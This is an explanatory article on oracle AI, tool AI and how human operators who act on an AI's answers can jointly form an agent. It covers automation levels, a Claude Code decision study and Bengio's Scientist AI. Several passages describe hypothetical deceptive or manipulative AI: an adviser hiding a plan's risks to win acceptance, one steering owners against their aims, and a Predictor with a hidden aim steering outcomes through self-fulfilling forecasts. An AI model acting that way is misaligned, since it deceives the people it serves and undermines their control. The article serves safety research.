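# Human operators and question-answering AI: when acting on the answers makes an agent

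## Question-answering AI and the people who act on its answers

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was already considering the proposal in 2005. Researchers have argued ever since about whether an oracle would be a safe way to use an AI far more capable than people. Much of that argument is about whether the system would have goals of its own and how to confine it if it did.

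A separate problem arises when a person repeatedly asks an oracle for advice, acts on it and reports the result. This process can work towards a goal for months. Although the oracle only answers questions and a human carries out every step, the process as a whole can behave much like the goal-seeking AI that the oracle's advocates hoped to avoid building.

### The terms

Bostrom's example of an oracle that already exists is the pocket calculator, which beats any human at arithmetic and does nothing else (from Katja Grace's summary of his book in *Superintelligence 15*, 2014). A chatbot that can only reply is a much broader oracle.

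A predictor outputs probabilities or likely continuations. A weather service that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% is a predictor, and so is a language model in its raw form, which takes text and outputs what probably comes next. Developers can build an oracle on a predictor because, if the text opens with a question, a likely continuation is an answer.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought AI agents were both dangerous and unnecessary. He coined the term "tool AI" for an alternative that works out options and displays them but leaves action to the user. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, his example was Google Maps, which computes a route from a great deal of data and shows it to a driver, who then drives. A route finder is also an oracle in a small way. That term describes the system's output, and calling the system a tool adds a claim about who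 acts.

The whole dispute depends on what "agent" means. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

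Their smallest worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so one time in four it slides the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. Suppose the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, and the mouse learns of the change. The mouse passes the test for agency if it switches to going left, while a clockwork toy that always rolls right fails, even if it often found the cheese before.

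The operator is the person who questions the system and acts, or lets others act, on its answers. With a route finder, the operator is the driver. The loop is the cycle of asking, answering, acting, observing the result and asking again with that result included. A driver who misses a turning and asks again from the new position has completed the loop once.

A program called a scaffold can also run the loop, by calling a model repeatedly, passing on its outputs and feeding the results back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple example in which the task is to find out who was US president when the first iPhone came out. The model writes a line of reasoning and a search request. The scaffold adds the search result, a release date of 29 June 2007, to the model's text, and the model writes a second request, for the president in 2007. When that result comes back, the model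 writes the final answer. The model produces only text, and the scaffold passes on the search requests and returns the results, as a person at a keyboard would otherwise have done.

Engineers often call such an arrangement an agent without applying any test like the one for the mouse. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, models an agent as a language model together with the context it receives and the tools available to it. By that usage, a chatbot becomes an agent when it is given tools. Kenton and colleagues instead require that the system's behaviour change when its effects change.

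### Why an oracle looked safe

Oracles were attractive partly because their task is easy to state. Bostrom (2005), in an email headed *Re: Passive AI*, compared an oracle with a rival proposal, an AI that would remake the world in line with what humanity would want on reflection. Nobody knew how to write down that goal, but an oracle's instructions might take only a couple of lines: find the most accurate answer possible in five seconds, using these circuits and these sources, and print it on ten pages. Its owners could then ask for a cancer drug, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI, before launching anything that acted by itself. Bostrom added that he had no settled opinion on whether this was the best route.

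The other attraction was that an oracle would affect the world only through the people who read its answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. If that holds, a bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed further advantages. Operators can fully apply methods of physical confinement to an oracle because it only needs to print. It also needs less understanding of human intentions than a machine that carries out commands. Even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, and operators could compare answers from several oracles.

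Bostrom also saw a drawback in oracles, which give great power to whoever may question them and little protection if that person is foolish. Grace's summary of the same chapter compares oracles with what Bostrom called genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on their own over long periods. Each kind of system could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve. An oracle, for example, could print a blueprint for somebody to build from. Grace remarked that human direction and goal-directedness in the machine are, broadly, substitutes, since either the person or the machine has to supply the aim.

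So the safety of the arrangement depends heavily on the reader, and critics objected to this early. Bostrom's email quotes Michael Wilson, another participant in the discussion, who warned that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it optimise the world "using you as intermediary". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), was uneasy about people with merely human minds wielding powers that no human could have invented. He asked whether the oracle would consider the consequences of its answers and care about them as its users do. If it does not, the users have to manage those consequences themselves.

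Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, put the difficulty in its barest form: make the confinement perfect, and the AI can still affect the world through its answers. They simulated an oracle that forecasts the profits of fictional companies whose investors and customers read the forecasts. A published forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the figure forecast. A company on course to make 6, with a published forecast of 6, makes 7.8. (One of their remedies is an oracle that answers as if nobody would ever read it.)

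Yudkowsky's second objection, which Grace quotes, is that an AI needs something like goals just to decide how to think about a hard question. That may be right, but the problem of the loop arises even for an oracle with nothing like a goal.

### A shop owner asks thirty questions

Take a shop owner who asks an oracle each week how to raise profit, follows the answer, reports the takings and asks again.

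A very simple shop can show what the repetition adds. It sells pies that cost £1 each to make. At a price of *p* pounds it sells 400 − 80*p* pies a week, though neither the owner nor the oracle has this formula. Weekly profit is (*p* − 1)(400 − 80*p*), which peaks at £320 at a price of £3. The owner's question always includes the past prices and profits, and the oracle answers by a crude, fixed rule. If the last ten-pence change raised profit, the answer is to move the price another ten pence in the same direction. If it lowered profit, the answer is to reverse the change. The owner starts at £2, and the first answer is to raise the price.

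In week 16 a rival opens across the road. Customers now care more about price, the shop sells only 400 − 100*p* pies, and the best price falls to £2.50. For comparison, a second owner has an identical shop and a far better oracle, which had exact information about the customers. This owner asked it a single question in week 1, got the correct answer, £3, and never asked again.

| Week | Price, asking weekly | Profit, asking weekly | Profit, asking once (£3 throughout) |
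|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.00 | £240 | £320 |
| 11 | £3.00 | £320 | £320 |
| 16 (rival opens) | £3.10 | £189 | £200 |
| 22 | £2.50 | £225 | £200 |
| 30 | £2.50 | £225 | £200 |

For the first ten weeks, the one good answer does much better. Once the rival opens, that answer is out of date and cannot change, while the weekly shop is ahead by week 18 and settles within ten pence of the new best price. The weekly loop adjusts to the rival even though its oracle is much worse than the one that was asked once.

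The oracle applies the same rule in week 30 as in week 1 and keeps no memory between questions, and the owner still copies each answer onto the price tag. Only the question changes, growing by one line of results a week. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) describes this arrangement in general form. The simplest oracle in its framework is stationary, meaning it draws its response to a question *q* from a distribution D(*q*) that stays the same on every call. The machine that asks the questions keeps a transcript of earlier questions and responses, (*q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ₋₁), and may use any part of it to compose the next question, *q*ᵢ. A stationary oracle's answers can therefore change over time, because each question can include the history. In the shop, the owner fills the role of the asking machine and adds the takings to the transcript.

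Wang compares this with an "agentic oracle" that has exactly the same capacity to generate responses. Before returning an answer, it can pose its own sub-questions, evaluate the results, revise its plan and decide when to stop. The two differ in where this loop runs.

By Kenton and colleagues' test, the weekly arrangement looks like an agent, because its prices would have been different if customers had responded differently. In week 16 customers did respond differently, and the prices changed in response. The single answer is more like the rock in the pipe, which fit perfectly until the pipe changed. The case is awkward because a real owner would notice the empty shop and do something about it. The owner was an agent before the loop started, so finding agency somewhere in the loop proves little. The remaining question is where the skill at finding the right price comes from, since the owner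 knows nothing about demand and the oracle only answers questions.

Which system counts as the agent depends partly on where one draws the boundary, as Kenton and colleagues found with a thermostat. By their definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, because it will not adapt if someone converts the heater it controls into a cooler. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the conversion. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary tightly around the oracle in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They describe oracles as systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own, then add that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text.

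In late 2026, the same language models produce chat answers and drive automated agents, so replacing the shop owner with software requires a scaffold but no new model. More than a billion people use AI. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, though Radar Digital noted in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) that this count can include the same person more than once. Gizmodo reported that Google's Gemini had passed a billion monthly users.

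There are four views of the loop. The first is that the shop owner remains the agent, because the oracle only displays options and the owner decides. The second is that the owner and oracle together form a single agent, with abilities and perhaps aims that neither has alone. The third is that even a forecast with no advice in it steers events through the people who read and react to it. The fourth is that competition will remove the owner from the loop, because a shop that waits for someone to read each answer will lose to one that doesn't.

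## The seven jobs of a human operator

Each week the pie-shop owner has a goal, turns it into a question, judges the answer, settles on a price, changes the tag and writes down the takings. The owner could also stop at any point. An operator therefore has seven jobs: setting the aim, framing the question, checking the answer, choosing among answers, carrying out the choice, reporting back and stopping. A machine can take over any one of these and leave the rest to the person. Much the same can happen when a person keeps doing a job out of habit, without thinking about it.

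### What each job adds

The operator sets the aim that the loop works towards. The shop's oracle would help the owner cut prices as readily as raise them, and the loop moves towards profit only because the owner asks about profit. Habit is probably the bigger danger here. An owner who once needed money to clear a debt may keep asking about profit for years after paying it off, even if a free Saturday would be worth more to them by then.

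Framing turns the aim into a question the system can answer. Suppose the owner asks how to raise takings, assuming that higher takings mean higher profit. Before the rival opens, takings are highest at a price of £2.50, which gives the shop a profit of £300 a week, but a price of £3 would give it £320. The answer is correct, but following it costs the owner £20 a week. Software can also do the framing. For example, a route app treats the fastest route as the best one, and the user may never notice that they could have asked a different question.

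Checking lets the operator use information the system lacks. Suppose roadworks keep customers away from a shop for a week. Profit falls, and the shop's oracle recommends reversing the last price change, even though that change didn't cause the fall. An owner who has seen the roadworks can ignore the advice. Without that check, the loop attributes the effects of every chance event to prices.

A question often leaves something open, which the operator settles by choosing. Before the rival arrives, prices of £2.50 and £3.50 both make £300 a week in profit, but the shop sells 200 pies at the lower price and 120 at the higher. The owner might choose the lower price for a busier shop, or the higher one for a shorter morning at the oven. An oracle that returns only one of the two prices takes that choice away from the owner, perhaps only because of a tie-breaking rule in its code.

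Carrying out the AI's answers keeps the person in touch with the details and gives them a last chance to refuse. It also limits the speed of the loop, since an owner working by hand changes a price once a week, while software could change it every minute.

The next answer depends on what the owner reports back. An owner who leaves out an embarrassing week will get different advice, and one who stops reporting is no better off than an owner who asked only once. A direct feed from the till would be more accurate, but the owner would no longer need to look at the figures, and most owners find out that something is wrong by looking at them.

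Stopping includes both refusing a single answer and abandoning the loop. The shop's pricing rule has no final step, so it would keep moving the price ten pence a week for as long as anyone asked. Stopping is the only job that still helps when the other six have gone badly. A person can lose the ability to stop just by no longer considering it, even if the machine hasn't changed.

### Earlier ways of dividing the work

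Engineers drew up lists like this long before chatbots. Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divided a human supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming roughly match setting the aim and framing the question, monitoring and diagnosing match checking, and intervening includes stopping. Sheridan's list doesn't include carrying out the actions because he was thinking of factories and aircraft, where the machine does that.

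The best-known scheme comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Engineers were then writing short programs for such arms. One such program unscrewed a nut by giving it half a turn, pulling, and turning again if it still resisted. The operator showed the arm where the nut was, pressed a button, and could take back the controls at any moment.

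Sheridan and Verplank ranked such arrangements on ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reprinted the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
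| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The machine takes over choosing across levels 2 to 4 and carrying out at level 5. From level 6 upwards, the person has less and less chance to stop anything. The scale does not include setting the aim, presumably because everyone working on undersea arms assumed that a person would set it, such as removing a nut.

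Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought a single number was too coarse to describe how automated a task is. They split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level of automation. A single mid-range score would hide the fact that a route app is highly automated in the first three stages and not at all in the last, where the driver still controls the car.

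In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objected to a more basic assumption, that more automation must reduce human control. He put the two on separate axes and argued that designers should seek high levels of both. A lift, for example, is highly automated, but passengers keep control because they pick the floor and can press the stop button.

The usual scheme for AI agents now starts from the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles and illustrates them with the same agent and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

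- As an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports. (This is a narrower sense of "operator" than the one used so far.)
- A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time.
- A consultant comments on the plan and can pause the agent or ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it needs a password, say, or a signature on something consequential. The agent picks a format for the report and asks for a yes.
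- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as the developer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can still require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles to rate agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

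Some steps between the roles are larger than others. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses much the same risk as an agent that needs no approval. They also ask how designers can keep approvers from accepting requests without checking them. A tired or trusting user who does this can go from approver to observer even though no one has changed a setting.

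### Five cases

These schemes all start with a person who wants something done and a machine that helps. In 2026 the roles can also be reversed. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes an online marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks the agents cannot do, such as making deliveries and taking photographs. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, the site had more than 11,000 job ads early in the year, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid a person to bring more beer when it detected that the supply was low.

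The table shows who would typically hold each job in that case and in four more familiar ones.

| Job | Driver with a route app | Doctor with a diagnostic aid | Programmer pasting code from a chatbot | User approving an agent's commands | Courier working for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Driver | Doctor and patient | Programmer | User | Agent, within its owner's aim |
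| Framing the question | Driver names the place; app assumes "fastest" | Doctor | Programmer | User at first, then agent | Agent |
| Checking the answer | Driver, by watching the road | Doctor | Programmer, by reading and testing | User, one command at a time | Agent; courier sees only the errand |
| Choosing | App ranks routes; driver picks | Doctor | Chatbot gives one version; programmer takes it or leaves it | Agent, unless the user refuses | Agent |
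| Carrying out | Driver | Doctor and staff | Programmer | Agent | Courier |
| Reporting back | Phone, by its location signal | Doctor | Programmer, by pasting in error messages | Agent | Courier |
| Stopping | Driver | Doctor | Programmer | User | Agent or its owner; courier can only drop the errand |

The earlier schemes do not include the courier. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the agent's owner or the agent itself. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no level at which the computer decides and a person carries out the decision. The courier is not an operator either, because the courier has not asked the system anything.

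### Which jobs matter most

The driver and the courier do the same physical work, following a machine's directions to an address, but only the driver chose the address and can turn round. Carrying out the steps is therefore poor evidence of control. Conversely, the user who approves an agent's commands may never touch a file but still decides what the agent is for and when it stops.

Setting the aim and being able to stop therefore matter most. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt reached a similar view of action in general, using the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with the speed and direction and may never touch the controls. In Carter's account, the coasting is still the driver's action because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) builds on this idea and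 argues that control identifies agency.

By that standard, the power to stop counts even if nobody uses it, as long as it would work. The courier's power would not work, because if the courier dropped the beer, the agent could hire someone else. RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles by December 2026. The convention's organisers could presumably have shut the agent down, although they delivered nothing themselves.

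An aim can also be too vague to give the operator much control. Someone who tells an agent to "make money" leaves nearly everything to the agent, including things they would have had strong views about. The vaguer the aim, the more the operator's control depends on framing and choosing.

The harder problem is that stopping depends on checking. Frankfurt's driver can see the road, but an observer with a log too long to read can't tell when to press the off switch. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned about industrial plants that run themselves and leave the operator responsible only when something goes wrong. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people in a laboratory control task did better when the machine took over the carrying out, as long as everything ran normally, but recovered less well when the automation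 failed. So carrying out does contribute to control, by keeping the person ready to do the other jobs.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this applies to AI agents as well. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging accuracy and foreseeing side effects, and long use erodes the skills they need to check its work. They also criticize classifications of user roles for overlooking how much mental work each role demands. That criticism is fair to the table above too, which shows who holds each job but not whether they are able to do it.

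### Who decides what in Claude Code

Anthropic can partly measure how people and an agent divide these jobs in practice. In Claude Code, its coding tool, a user types a request and the Claude model reads files, edits code and runs commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

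The study sorts each session into one of nine kinds of work. Writing, fixing and testing code, together with directing other agents, made up 56% of sessions. The rest involved running software, exploring or planning, and producing analysis or prose. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session and divides them into planning decisions (the task, the general approach and when the work is finished) and execution decisions (details such as how the code is written and which files and commands to use). It attributes each decision to either the user or Claude.

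On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, occasionally more than a hundred. It took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Of the seven jobs, most users kept the aim and much of the framing but gave up nearly all of the execution. The percentages give every decision equal weight, though, and one execution decision, such as which database to delete from, can matter more than a dozen planning decisions.

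Claude rated each user's expertise at the task by how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. These are largely measures of framing and checking, so the findings on expertise help show which of the operator's jobs make a difference. Experts handed over more of the work, with Claude taking about 12 actions and producing 3,200 words per prompt, against 5 actions and 600 words for novices. Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for everyone rated intermediate or above. Once a session had run into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the rest.

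The ability to write the code mattered much less. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can apparently direct the work almost as well as a programmer.

The success rates by expertise come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. The rates by occupation are not adjusted in this way. Both sets of rates rely on a model's reading of transcripts. Expertise and success are both judged from the same transcript, so a session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code. It also left out sessions that run without a person, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, so the 70% figure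 applies only to sessions where someone was present to make decisions.

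## The view that the person remains the agent

On the first view, a person who acts on an oracle's answers remains the agent, however capable the oracle becomes. Karnofsky made an early case for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the institute had simply assumed that a very capable AI would have to be an agent, and he offered Google Maps as a counterexample. A user who dislikes the route it displays can change the settings or ignore the route. He argued that the program has no overall quantity to maximise, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone. A LessWrong post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints the relevant part of the critique, and Yudkowsky replied at length later in 2012.

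### Display or execute

Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one instruction. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises for the user what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well. As long as the calculation is a separate step, programmers can choose either instruction to follow it. One of his examples was Watson, IBM's question-answering program. It ran as an agent when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its leading answers, with a score for each, and left someone else to speak.

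He distinguished this from an oracle as the term was then used. As he read them, the institute's researchers pictured an oracle as either a hostile AI locked in a box or an AI whose designers had somehow made it want to help. He thought a tool would have no wishes, so nobody would need to contain it. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not be trying to deceive anyone.

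Some critics objected that a good calculation needs good data, and that collecting data is itself a way of acting. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as given. If more data would help, the tool displays a suggestion to collect it, with reasons, and people decide whether to do so. He added that people could skip some of these reviews once it was clear that the steps worked as intended. That would be a sensible way to save effort, but it would pass checking, one of the operator's jobs, to the machine because it had worked well so far.

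A comment under the reprinted post raised a harder problem. The first step predicts what A would lead to, which could mean what would happen if people carried out A or what would happen if the program displayed A. The two predictions differ whenever people might ignore or misunderstand the advice. A program that relies on the second prediction chooses its words for their effect on the reader, even though its only instruction is to display them.

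### Advice that need not persuade

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a text, designing a machine or developing a new service, and calls the full range "comprehensive AI services". The collection might deliver agents among its products, but it need not be an agent itself. In an engineering design service, for example, one component would turn a conversation with the client into a technical specification. Another would generate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. No component is tasked with optimising the state of the world or improving itself. The client stays involved because part of the service is finding out what people want.

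Advice seems to be the difficult case for this view, since its purpose is to change what somebody does. Drexler proposed optimising advice for its results *if the client accepts it*, not for its results overall.

Suppose an adviser has two plans for the pie shop. The dull plan would add £100 a week, but there is only a 40% chance that the owner will follow it. The exciting plan would add £60 a week, and there is a 90% chance that the owner will follow it. An adviser optimised for overall results compares 0.4 × £100 = £40 with 0.9 × £60 = £54 and recommends the exciting plan. An adviser optimised for results if the owner follows the advice compares £100 with £60 and recommends the dull one.

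The gap is wider when the adviser can deceive. If concealing a risk in the dull plan raises the chance of acceptance from 40% to 90%, the first adviser's expected result rises from £40 to £90. The second adviser's score is £100 either way, so it gains nothing by lying.

The condition needs careful wording. Suppose developers train an adviser on records of past clients and reward it according to how well clients did after following its advice. The adviser could score well by phrasing a plan so that only owners of thriving shops would try it. The right measure is what would happen if this particular owner carried out the plan, which can be quite different from what happened to the owners who chose to carry it out.

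Drexler also suggested that advisers offer several options with their benefits, drawbacks and risks, because people often can't measure everything they care about on one scale. He argued that if an AI can make excellent decisions, it can suggest excellent options, and that people making strategic decisions usually have time to consider them. He was less confident about what developers would sell, because when they compete for users, the most popular advice may be the most seductive.

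### The same answer for two owners

Both authors rely on a more general argument about truthful answers. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, and a message's effects depend on how the listener responds, so an agent's message should change when the listener's likely response changes. A truthful oracle's answer depends only on the question and the facts, so it stays the same whatever the listener plans to do. Agents are worrying because they adjust to people's reactions, including attempts to stop them, and an oracle doesn't gain that property when somebody acts on its answer.

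The pie shop with the crude pricing oracle, before the rival opens, is an example of this. The first owner wants profit and moves the price ten pence each week in the direction the oracle recommends. A second owner has an identical shop but wants to feed as many people as possible without making a loss. This owner asks the oracle the same question about profit each week, then moves the price the opposite way.

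Both owners start at £2 and are told to raise the price. The first owner raises it and profit goes up, so the rule's advice is to raise it again. The second owner cuts it and profit goes down, so the rule's advice is to reverse the cut, which also means raising the price. For ten weeks the two owners get the same advice. By week 11 the first is charging £3, selling 160 pies and making £320 profit. The second is charging £1, selling 320 pies and making no profit, as intended.

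Now replace the oracle with an adviser that aims at profit and has noticed what each owner does with its advice.

| Adviser | First owner hears | First owner's price, week 11 | Second owner hears | Second owner's price, week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful oracle | "Raise", ten times | £3 | "Raise", ten times | £1 |
| Adviser aiming at profit | "Raise", ten times | £3 | "Cut", ten times | £3 |

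The oracle gives both owners the same answers, and the outcomes follow the owners' aims. The profit-seeking adviser gives them different answers, and both shops end up at the price it was aiming for, against the second owner's wishes.

The example also separates skill from aim. The oracle provided the skill of finding the direction of higher profit, but that skill was equally useful for raising profit and for lowering it. This is probably the best reason for calling the owner the agent.

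The argument refutes the claim that an oracle becomes as much of an agent as any other system as soon as somebody acts on its answers, but it does not show that every use of an oracle is safe. It also assumes that there is a true answer before anyone reacts to it, which is not the case when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads an attempt to design an oracle whose answers would not depend on their effects. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called the proposal Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world without trying to change it.

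They describe agency as having three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Their example of someone without any is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing, and so does a classifier whose designers arbitrarily give one category twice the weight of another.

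Proponents of Scientist AI argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world), so removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI is supposed to keep the intelligence but have no goals and very few affordances, since it can only state probabilities.

One part of the system, the world model, proposes theories that explain the data and weighs them by how simple they are and how well they fit. The other part, the inference machine, takes a question with its context, X, and a possible answer, Y, and averages over the theories to return the probability of Y given X. Each query has exactly one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, which leaves no freedom to pick an answer for the effects it would have.

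Contradictory questions, which ask for the probability of Y given an impossible X, are an exception. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, which in this case is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so a system with a hidden aim could choose answers that serve that aim. The designers therefore want to exclude such questions.

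The inference machine also keeps no record of earlier queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal requires memory, because a system must keep track of the outcome it has chosen to pursue. But the person using the system can supply that memory. The shop's pricing oracle had no memory either, yet the shop adapted to its rival because the owner included past results in every question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn their oracle into an agent in much the same way, by repeatedly asking what to do next and feeding back the results.

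### The Predictor and the Scaffold

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explicitly divides the work between a Predictor and a Scaffold. The Predictor only estimates probabilities. The Scaffold, which is code that people can inspect, calls the Predictor and determines whether to release its answer. Any goals belong in the Scaffold or with the people using it.

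Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a software patch. The Scaffold proposes installing it. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system then compares these estimates with limits that people have set, and either installs the patch, asks for human approval or does not install it.

The Predictor is meant to be honest, in the sense that its answers depend on its data, starting assumptions and type of model, and not on the effects those answers might have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor or it has too little computing power.

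The plan for achieving this starts with the training data. Language models that learn to continue human text may pick up the aims of the people who wrote it. For Scientist AI, developers would instead record most text as evidence that somebody said something. If a company announces that its product is safe, the record would show only that the company said so on a certain date. The Predictor would then use all the evidence to answer the separate question of whether the product is safe.

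The second element is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deployed answers never influence how developers update or select the model. This rules out rewarding a Predictor when its users prosper. Less obviously, it also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out most accurate, because a version could achieve that accuracy by making the world easier to predict. Developers may include events after release in later training data, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

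Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right is self-fulfilling, so if the Predictor forecasts 60%, the chance becomes 60%. Because all these forecasts are equally accurate, a Predictor with a hidden aim could use them to steer the marker. To bring it to position 5, the Predictor would forecast 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

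The formal version of consequence-invariance rules this out by requiring the Predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike. At position 0, it must forecast a 50% chance of a step in either direction. It must also give a step to the right at 3 the same probability as a step to the left at −3. Steering towards 5 would break this rule because it would mean favouring the right at both positions. The rule allows a pull towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. A partly trained Predictor may break the rule through ordinary errors, so the requirement applies to the training process, which must not favour one mirror image over the other.

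### What the safety bound covers

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To limit the damage, the Scaffold withholds any answer whose release would, by the Predictor's own estimate, raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit, compared with a system that never answered. They then prove a bound:

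P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are illustrative, because neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The proof is short, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, and the case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors.

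Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversation, 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That figure depends mostly on the errors being independent, which Bengio and colleagues do not assume in the theorem. A single blind spot, such as underestimating how slowly a person can become dependent on a chatbot, could produce thousands of the errors at once. Bengio and colleagues accept that the rarity argument weakens if harmful errors tend to be ones that training barely penalises. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

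The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor, all of which matter for a loop. Even a perfect Predictor would need a further assumption, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time. An operator who asks every week for a year could receive many acceptable answers that together amount to a dangerous course of action.

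Bengio and colleagues write in their abstract that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". The theorem is the same whether the goals come from a person or from the Scaffold's code. If the programme succeeds, it will show that the Predictor is not the agent, but whether a person is the agent will still depend on who controls the Scaffold.

### When answers do vary with the listener

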